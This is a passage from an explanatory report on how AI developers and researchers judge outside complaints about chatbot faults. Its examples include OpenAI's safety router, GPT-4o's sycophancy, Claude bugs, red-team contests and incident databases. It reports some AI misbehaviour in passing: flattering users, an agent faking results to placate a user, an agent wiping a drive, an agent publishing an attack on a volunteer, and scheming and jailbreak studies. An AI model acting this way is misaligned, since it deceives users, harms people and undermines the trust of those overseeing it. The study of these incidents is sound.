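The second case involved ChatGPT switching between models, which OpenAI had partly announced. On 2 September 2025 the company said a router would send some conversations to a different model in moments of "acute distress". On 27 September an X user reported that ChatGPT was passing messages to an undocumented model called `gpt-5-chat-safety`.

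Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied the next day in a post copied by Willison (2025). Turley confirmed that OpenAI was testing a router for "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress. The router could switch models for a single message. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but The Decoder points out that users otherwise got no notice.

Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges using data that recorded which model had answered, which is better evidence than asking the chatbot. The request "Distil that last reply for me" went to GPT-5, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", which included the user's name for the chatbot, went to the safety model. Nothing in the second message suggests distress, so the router was redirecting more than OpenAI had first described.

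Lex calls the evidence irrefutable, which is fair for the router's existence but not for its rules. The two requests differ in both the praise and the name, and Lex doesn't report repeating them. The exchanges all came from one person's tests, and a language model sorted them. The title is also a little unfair, since Lex's own timeline includes the announcement of 2 September.

The people complaining were getting answers from a model other than GPT-5. OpenAI could have said truthfully that GPT-5's weights hadn't changed, but that wouldn't have addressed their complaints.

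### What the companies and their critics argue

Amodei made the fullest case for the companies. He had seen the same complaints about every major company's models. He said the complaints were constant, but tests on users and changes to the system prompt were infrequent, so most complaints must have had another cause. People might have changed their wording without noticing, he suggested, and "Do task X" and "Can you do task X?" can get different answers. They might also have become more aware of a model's limits as the excitement wore off.

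He also thought secretly swapping a model's weights would make little practical sense. Retraining a model to say "certainly" less often, for example, changes many other things, so Anthropic tests each new version before releasing it. In the same interview, he explained lazy coding by saying that if developers crudely penalise a model for long answers, it may learn to write "Rest of the code goes here" instead of finishing a program. The developers would not have intended this or done it to save money. He was talking about models in general and offered no data, so this is only a plausible explanation for GPT-4's behaviour in 2023.

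OpenAI had made a similar argument that December. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* summarises posts in which the company said that two training runs on the same data can produce models with different writing styles, test scores and willingness to answer. OpenAI called the process an "artisanal, multi-person effort". If that is right, a company can make a model worse at something without intending to.

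A company also can't easily prove that it changed nothing. It could publish its deployment records, but outsiders would have to trust that they were complete. Anthropic's postmortems count somewhat in its favour, because the company described faults that outsiders could hardly have traced, including the compiler bug, and gave customers new reasons to be angry.

Critics reply that nobody outside the company can check its denials. They can also point out that the company had a motive to save money. Semafor cites an early 2023 estimate that ChatGPT cost OpenAI nearly $700,000 a day to run. Such a motive is a reason not to rely on the company's word alone, though it isn't evidence that the company acted on it.

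Some critics care more about being able to choose a model than about the quality of its answers. One subscriber quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides" and said the menu for choosing a model was now "basically UI theater". One user, Lex, suggests that giving people a different model from the one they selected could break Australian consumer law. This opinion doesn't depend on whether the safety model gave worse answers.

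The critics don't need to assume that anyone lied. An employee asked in August 2025 or March 2026, before Anthropic had found Claude's faults, could have sincerely denied them and been wrong.

### Denials that nobody has tested

Outsiders don't appear to have tested the denials about busy periods properly, though these are among the easiest to check. For a few dollars a year, someone could send the same prompts every hour, using ones that are sensitive to changes in the model, and compare the results from busy and quiet times. Chauvin and colleagues monitored OpenAI's API hourly in 2025 and found no changes. This is mild evidence for OpenAI, but they weren't looking for a daily pattern and didn't test ChatGPT or Codex.

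Anthropic's 2024 denials are much harder to test now. A tester would need answers saved from Claude 3 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet before and after the complaints began, with the exact prompts and settings. The same is true of OpenAI's claim about 11 November, at least for the model inside ChatGPT.

Testing a company's denial of intent would take internal messages, the results the company had seen before it made a decision, or testimony from the people involved, because prompting a model cannot show what the company intended. Outsiders only know that Anthropic expected medium effort to make Claude Code slightly less intelligent because Anthropic told them.

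## How developers and researchers sort outside reports

Before a company can confirm or deny a complaint, its staff have to work out what happened in the conversation behind it. How much they can find out depends a lot on how the user sent the complaint.

### What comes with a complaint

When someone clicks thumbs up or down in the Claude app, Anthropic stores the entire conversation and the user's custom styles and preferences, which a screenshot may leave out. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the `/feedback` command in Claude Code sends the full conversation, including code, and can open a public issue on GitHub.

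When Claude Code shows the pop-up question "How is Claude doing this session?", it sends only the rating unless the user separately agrees to upload the transcript. A week of low ratings might suggest a fault, but nobody could reproduce it from the ratings alone. People who use Claude Code through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud get the rating question by default but not `/feedback`.

A company can use even a complete report only while it keeps it. In August 2025, Anthropic stored Claude Code feedback transcripts for 30 days. A transcript sent on 5 August, when the routing bug began, would have been due for deletion on 4 September, the day Anthropic started deploying the fix. By May 2026, Anthropic had extended the storage period to five years.

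A social media post usually lacks the version, the settings and the earlier messages. It can still help if the user explains how to repeat the problem. In April 2026, Anthropic credited people who had posted "specific, reproducible examples online" as well as those who had used `/feedback`.

Companies also pay outsiders for some reports, but seldom for ordinary bad answers. OpenAI excludes hallucinations and other model behaviour from its policy on security vulnerabilities. Its Safety Bug Bounty covers text that hijacks a user's agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, tricks that only make a model rude don't count. Neither programme would have been much use for reporting that GPT-4 had become lazy.

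### One complaint, five checks

Suppose a programmer named Maya posts on a Thursday that a company has swapped her coding assistant for a cheaper model. She writes that it has kept editing her `billing` folder since Tuesday, though she told it to leave that folder alone, and she attaches a screenshot.

The company first looks for the conversation in its logs. An engineer asks Maya to send it through the feedback command, and the record matches her screenshot, so she hasn't faked anything. She is using the same model snapshot as last week but a new version of the program, 2.14. She gave the instruction about `billing` three hours before the edit. A missing record wouldn't have proved that Maya was lying, because she might have used another account or the company might already have deleted the conversation.

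Next, the engineer tries to repeat the fault on the same version. In 50 new sessions with the same instruction and task, the assistant never touches `billing`. It would be a mistake to close the case here. If a fault occurs with probability $p$, the chance of missing it in 50 independent tries is

$$(1-p)^{50}$$

which is still above 5% for any fault that occurs less than about 5.8% of the time. The new sessions also lack Maya's three hours of earlier work. When the engineer replays Maya's own session from an hour before the edit, the assistant edits the folder in 72 of 200 tries. Anthropic's caching bug was hard to reproduce for a similar reason, since it needed a session that had been idle for an hour.

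For the third check, the company compares the share of the assistant's edits that affected and unaffected users undo. It uses this measure because calculating it doesn't require reading everyone's conversations.

| Length of session | Version 2.13 | Version 2.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Over an hour | 2.1% | 5.9% |

The rise in undone edits appears only in long sessions on the new version. People who update early may be more demanding than others, but then they would probably undo more edits in short sessions too. Comparing randomly chosen groups would give better evidence, and a company can do this if it releases a change gradually. Anthropic already sends changes to small "canary" groups first.

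The engineer then matches the start of the problem to recent releases. Maya noticed it on Tuesday, and the daily figures rise from Monday evening, when the company released 2.14. That release contained three changes: a new way of summarising long conversations, an instruction to be brief, and a faster file search. All three had passed code review, but reviewing suspect changes again can be worthwhile. When Anthropic gave two of its models the code changes behind its caching bug, Opus 4.6 missed the bug and Opus 4.7 found it, but only with access to the related code.

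Finally, the engineer undoes the changes one at a time and replays Maya's session 200 times for each.

| Change removed | Replays in which the assistant edits `billing` |
|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| Faster file search | 70 |
| New summaries | 4 |
| Instruction to be brief | 6 |

Removing either the new summaries or the instruction almost eliminates the fault, so it needs both. When the assistant summarises a conversation, it now follows the instruction to be brief and leaves out Maya's rule about `billing`. Each change could have passed its tests without the other. Anthropic described a real fault of this kind when it wrote that its limit on message length had hurt Claude's coding "in combination with other prompt changes". If each change in 2.14 had been enough to cause the fault by itself, removing them one at a time would have misled the engineer, because the fault would have remained each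 time.

Maya described the symptom correctly but got its cause wrong. She could have made only some of these checks herself. She could have used her transcript to try to repeat the session and, because the program runs on her computer, reinstalled 2.13 to compare the two versions. But she couldn't look at other people's sessions, find out which server had answered her, or undo a change on the company's side. If the fault had been in the serving layer, like Claude's routing bug, she could have collected little more than a count of bad answers and the date they started.

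### What researchers and databases ask for

Researchers who collect reports of flaws usually want evidence of a pattern. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how reviewers checked each report quickly and gave a full review only to those that passed. They sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because a report gave one example of a known kind of failure, which didn't show that the model failed systematically.

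The organisers recorded every prompt and answer, so a participant couldn't hide a long run of good answers and report only the bad ones. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match the data.

The reviewers offered $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. They stopped paying $50 for single *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, after the first day because so many people sent them in. One security engineer complained about this, then learned to demonstrate broader failures and won several of the larger prizes.

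The reports also led the reviewers to discover that they had set OLMo's safety filter more permissively than they intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted the model again with an instruction to refuse, but this didn't guarantee a refusal. Participants couldn't see this setting, so they could report its effects but not identify it as the cause.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, tried to make such reports more uniform. They compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most forms recorded the model's name but left other details to free text, if they collected them at all. Developers said they also needed the version, the user's location and how the user had reached the model. A report that named only "Claude" could refer to the website, the API or another company's product.

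The researchers consulted 49 experts and found that people who report flaws wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted detail. Their form is a compromise and has six required fields. The conversation's identifier, the steps to reproduce the fault and any statistical results are optional, so a minimal report could leave a developer with little to test. Some of the experts objected to a section on what had caused a flaw, because outsiders often can't know whether the training data or the system prompt was responsible.

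Longpre and colleagues' reporting form accepts any kind of flaw, whether or not it has caused harm. That choice drew on their earlier paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They haven't yet measured whether the form produces more reports or helps developers fix flaws faster.

Incident databases are stricter about harm. The AI Incident Database invites people to submit an event when in doubt, but its editors don't accept every submission. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. They also tell editors to prefer sources such as court filings and company disclosures, and to avoid screenshots whose origin they can't trace.

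The database's guide normally excludes errors that occurred only in testing and "degraded performance" that had no meaningful consequences. By these rules, the decline of Claude Code in spring 2026, which Anthropic confirmed, wouldn't qualify unless someone documented serious effects. But an unproven claim can qualify, because the database records allegations of harm without independently judging every one. Whether a complaint is included therefore doesn't establish whether it is true, and editors mark uncertainty with words such as "reportedly".

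### The warning that OpenAI overruled

A developer can also misjudge a warning from its own staff. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it ran automated tests and an A/B test with a small number of users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

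OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but its checks before release didn't include a test for it. Its expert testers hadn't specifically identified sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI released the update because its test results were favourable, despite the testers' vague doubts.

Those numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed, because one of the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests was the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that had also helped to train the model. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their clicks produces more of it, and a test that counts clicks then records an improvement. Feedback buttons are a poor way to detect flattery because many people who are flattered will be pleased with the answer.

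In OpenAI's defence, a feeling that something is off doesn't prove much. The company hasn't published how often its testers had similar doubts about models that turned out to be fine, so outsiders can't tell how seriously it should have taken this one. But it could have investigated the doubt before deciding whether to release the model. For example, it could have given the old and new versions the same 200 messages in which a user proposes a bad idea, and counted how often each approved. If approvals had risen from 10% to 25%, this test would have had about a 98% chance of detecting the increase.

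OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let some volunteers try new models early. It also said it would block a release over behavioural problems even when the A/B results looked good.

### Which mistake costs more?

A check is worth making if

$$p \times d \times L > C$$

where $p$ is the chance that the report points to a real fault, $d$ is the chance that the check will find it, $L$ is the loss that finding it would prevent, and $C$ is the cost of the check.

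For a popular chatbot, $L$ can be very large. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o episode, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A fault that wasted ten minutes for one in a thousand of them would waste about 83,000 hours in total. Suppose an engineer can search the logs in one hour, with a 5% chance of finding the fault if it is real. If an engineer's hour counts the same as a user's, the search is worthwhile even if only one report in 4,000 is right. A full investigation that takes 1,000 hours and has a 50% chance of success is worthwhile if $p$ is above 2.4%.

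These figures are invented, but they show why it makes sense to start with quick checks and investigate further only if the evidence improves. Even quick checks take time, though. At an hour each, checking the Codex reports that OpenAI received in autumn 2025 would have kept more than 12 engineers busy full-time. Grouping similar reports would help. Security researchers suggested this to Longpre and colleagues because slight variations on one prompt could flood a reporting system.

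Acting on a false report can also do damage, since undoing a harmless change removes its benefits and may introduce new faults. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o slowly, partly to avoid causing other problems. When a change is easy to reverse, a company may not need to wait for proof. Anthropic reversed the top-k change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had not reproduced the bug there.

Dismissing a true report can be harmful because a small fault may grow. Anthropic didn't start investigating Claude until late August 2025, weeks after the first complaints. If it had found the routing bug sooner, the load-balancing change of 29 August couldn't have made it so much worse. But the bug was so small at first that engineers could easily have looked in early August and found nothing.

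## How often outside reports are wrong

Whether a complaint is worth checking depends partly on $p$, the chance that it points to a real fault. Nobody appears to have published a good estimate of $p$ for ordinary complaints about chatbots. Several published figures that resemble such an estimate measure other things.

| Rate | How to calculate it | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad-output rate | Bad answers ÷ all answers | Yes, for some products and some kinds of answer |
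| False-report rate | False alarms ÷ all reports | No, though contests that judge every entry come close |
| Wrong-cause rate | True reports that blame the wrong thing ÷ all true reports that name a cause | No |

How often a chatbot gives bad answers can be very different from how often reports of bad answers are true. A chatbot might give a bad answer once in a million times, yet nearly every report about it could be true, because most people who write in have seen one.

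Google's 2024 figure of under one policy violation per 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview is a bad-output rate. It counts each distinct query once, so an answer that a million people saw counts the same as one that a single person saw, and it includes only the violations that Google found. The 9% error rate from Oumi's later test is also a bad-output rate, but it counts any wrong answer to a factual question and is about 600,000 times as high. Neither figure measures what share of the screenshots posted in May 2024 were fake.

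### Rejected reports aren't always false

At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, 2,244 people tried to make eight AI models break their rules or give false information. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, list 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which 2,702 (42%) were accepted. The slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39%, which would be correct for about 5,950 submissions, so perhaps that figure leaves out submissions that never got a verdict.

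Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) gave the 2,702 as 15.5% of conversations, which is correct, but that total includes conversations that nobody submitted. ITPro Today described 2,702 as the number of submissions. It also reported that judges accepted 76% of the attempts to produce faulty maths but 45% of those to produce legal misinformation, so the rejection rate depended heavily on the task. The organisers counted every message, so a rejected entry was probably a real conversation that didn't meet the challenge.

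The 2024 contest, on the open model OLMo, drew 200 reports. McGregor and colleagues don't say how many they accepted, but the prize money sets an upper limit. They paid out $7,400, of which one security engineer won $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus and two of the $500 prizes for showing a systematic flaw. The remaining $5,050 could pay for at most ten more $500 prizes, so at most 12 of the 200 reports, or 6%, won one. Many of the other 94% still showed real failures, so 94% isn't the false-report rate.

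OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Bug Bounty in March and doesn't appear to have published how many reports it rejects. According to SecurityWeek, the top payment of $7,500 is for severe problems that researchers can reproduce consistently. A rejected report could therefore describe a real problem that was too mild or too rare.

Incident databases turn down true reports too. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of submissions that didn't meet the AI Incident Database's criteria. At least nine were about Israeli security forces using facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors didn't dispute that the systems existed, but they were waiting for a known case of mistaken identity. The database doesn't appear to have published a rejection rate either.

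The number of incidents the AI Incident Database accepts does not measure how often AI causes harm. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 additions from May to July 2026. At least 15 are from Kosovo, largely because Atherton had decided to work back through local news there.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has published figures for each step of a much larger search. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for *scheming*, which they define as covertly pursuing misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. They collected posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a shared chat link.

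| Step | Number left | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that a cheap language model flagged | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

The 99.5% of flagged posts that were rejected could include true reports. The cheap model had instructions to keep anything borderline, while Opus 4.6 had instructions to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. Under those instructions, Opus 4.6 should have rejected even a true report that an agent had deleted a file by accident.

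The researchers did not confirm all 698 incidents. Of these, 516 (74%) received the minimum score of 5, which the scoring rules allow even when the evidence is partial or its credibility is in some doubt. The only incident to score 8 had much better evidence. An agent had published a blog post attacking a volunteer who rejected its code for matplotlib, a widely used programming library. The volunteer documented the incident, and the agent's owner later released its system prompt, which contained no instructions to behave this way.

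The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts they had picked themselves. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their joint scores at 0.77. But the experts judged the same posts and images as the model, so a convincing fake could have fooled them all. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar check on ten incidents from the AI Incident Database, in which two experts' agreement about the severity of harm was only 0.31. Those experts also had to rely on the reports alone, so the check couldn't show whether any of the reports was true.

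Fifty-two posts are also too few to estimate how many of the 698 incidents don't belong. Suppose Opus 4.6 wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to just 0.2% of the flagged posts:

$$183{,}420 \times 0.002 \approx 367$$

That would be 41% of the 895 high-scoring posts. The 0.2% is hypothetical, and the real error rate may be lower, but this test couldn't have detected an error rate that small. Even a perfect result on 52 randomly chosen posts that deserved a low score would have ruled out only error rates above about 5.6%, and a 5.6% error rate would produce more than 10,000 wrong posts.

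Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some transcripts may be fake and that some users may have exaggerated. They also accept that a genuine transcript may show a mundane mistake, in which case a report can be right about what happened but wrong about the cause. In one case, a user asked a coding agent to clear a cache and the agent wiped the whole D: drive. The user lost the files whether the agent was scheming or had misunderstood the request. In another, the evidence of motive was an agent's statement that it had faked results "so you'd stop being angry". Models can write a plausible motive for almost anything, so the statement is weak evidence of why the agent faked them.

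The monthly count rose from 65 incidents to 319 during the study, while the number of flagged posts rose only 1.7-fold. This could reflect worse behaviour, but more people were also using agents, and nobody outside the companies knows how many conversations took place. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) cites a later count by the Loss of Control Observatory, which found over 300 incidents in July, nearly double June's total. If the two counts are comparable, July was a record by a small margin at most.

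### One genuine transcript, or 1,000 clean tries

Suppose a chatbot gives a certain dangerous answer once in 100 million prompts, and people send it a billion prompts a day. The expected number of dangerous answers is

$$10^9 \times 10^{-8} = 10 \text{ a day}$$

If one in ten people who get such an answer post it, a new, genuine screenshot will appear every day on average. If the chatbot gave the answer once in 10,000 prompts, there would be 100,000 a day. Someone who sees a single screenshot can't tell from it how common the answer is.

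Suppose a sceptic sends the prompt from the screenshot 1,000 times and never gets the dangerous answer. By the formula used for Maya's coding assistant, the chance of this would be $0.997^{1000} \approx 5\%$ if the true rate were 0.3%, so the sceptic can rule out only rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Across a billion prompts a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3 million dangerous answers. In general, $n$ clean tries rule out rates above roughly $3/n$, so ruling out rates above one in 100 million would take about 300 million clean tries.

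However, the one-in-100-million rate is an average over all users' prompts, while the sceptic tested only one prompt. Suppose ten people a day send an unusual prompt that triggers the fault every time. The average is still one in 100 million, but anyone with the exact prompt and settings could reproduce the fault on the first try.

### When complaints surge

Complaints that a model has got worse often come without any transcript, but there may be a lot of them at once. A surge is evidence of a fault only if surges are more likely when there is one. Let $f$ be the share of weeks with a real fault, $h$ the chance of a surge in such a week, and $g$ the chance of a surge in a week without a fault. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a surge has a fault behind it is

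$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{surge}) = \frac{fh}{fh + (1-f)g}$$

Suppose a fault causes a surge 80% of the time.

| Weeks with a fault ($f$) | Surges in 1% of other weeks | In 5% | In 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62% | 25% | 8% |
| 10% | 90% | 64% | 31% |
| 30% | 97% | 87% | 63% |

In the middle case in the table, 100 of 1,000 weeks have a fault, and 80 of those also have a surge in complaints. Of the other 900 weeks, 45 have a surge. So 80 of the 125 surges, or 64%, occur in weeks with a fault. If faults were rarer or users quicker to complain, an equally large surge would be much weaker evidence of a fault.

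Anthropic's published dates give a rough value of $f$ for Claude. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the faults described earlier affected at least one Claude model or product on 88 of 546 days, or about 16%. The true share is higher if there were faults that Anthropic never found or announced. But some of the known faults affected so few people that they might not have caused a surge.

Nobody has a comparable figure for $g$, because people rarely keep a record of surges that turn out to have no fault behind them. Price rises, viral posts, chance dips in daily benchmarks and users' rising standards could all contribute to such surges. If $f$ is 16% and $h$ is 80%, the chance that a surge has a fault behind it is 75% when $g$ is 5%, but 28% when $g$ is 40%.

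A real fault doesn't explain every complaint made while it lasts. If a company normally gets 100 complaints a week and gets 300 during a week with a fault, about a third of the 300 would probably have come in anyway.

### Sorting the episodes since 2023

Most of the claims in the episodes described so far fit one of the six outcomes set out at the beginning.

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Fabricated | Google suggested jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge; one of the viral Moltbook posts |
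| Mistake about what happened | Claude blackmailed a real engineer; Opus 4.6 lost 15 points of accuracy in a week |
| Real but apparently rare | Codex switched languages in mid-sentence; GPT-5.6 deleted people's personal folders |
| Real, but with an unsupported explanation | GPT-4 lost its ability to recognise primes; Claude Code got careless because Anthropic hid its thinking |
| Confirmed | Google recommended glue on pizza; GPT-4 Turbo left code unfinished; GPT-4o flattered users; Claude got worse in August 2025 and Claude Code in spring 2026; Google and OpenAI switched some users to other models |
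| Unresolved | OpenAI weakened GPT-4 to save money; GPT-4 did less work in December; Claude 3 got worse in 2024; someone tricked Gemini into writing "please die" |

Some of these placements are debatable. Opus 4.6 did get the scores that BridgeMind published, and the mistake was comparing scores on six tasks with scores on thirty. The Gemini message could also go under "real but apparently rare", since Google confirmed that Gemini wrote it and only the cause is in dispute.

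The share of false alarms in this table depends on what counts as one report. The spring 2026 dispute over Claude Code, which appears in three rows, would be scored as correct if treated as a single report, but would include several errors if each claim were counted separately. Of the six outside claims about Claude Code compared earlier, five described a real or probable symptom, but only one clearly identified its cause. Six well-known claims from one dispute are not enough to estimate how often outside reports name the wrong cause.

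The count is distorted further if right and wrong complaints don't become famous at the same rate. Suppose 1,000 complaints arrive and 100 are right. If 5% of the right ones become famous, because a company's postmortem publicises them, and only 0.5% of the wrong ones do, the famous set will contain about five right complaints and four or five wrong ones. Slightly more than half will be right, compared with 10% of all complaints. If lurid fakes spread more easily instead, so that 5% of the wrong complaints and 1% of the right ones become famous, the famous set will contain 45 wrong complaints and one right one. Both effects probably operate, and nobody knows which is stronger.

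Even without these distortions, there are too few episodes to estimate precisely how often outside reports are wrong. If seven out of 20 randomly chosen complaints were false alarms, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 59%.

A company could estimate the share of false alarms much better by drawing 400 complaints at random from its feedback system, before anyone knew which would become important, and checking each against its logs. The estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points, plus the share of complaints the engineers couldn't settle. No AI company appears to have published such an estimate.
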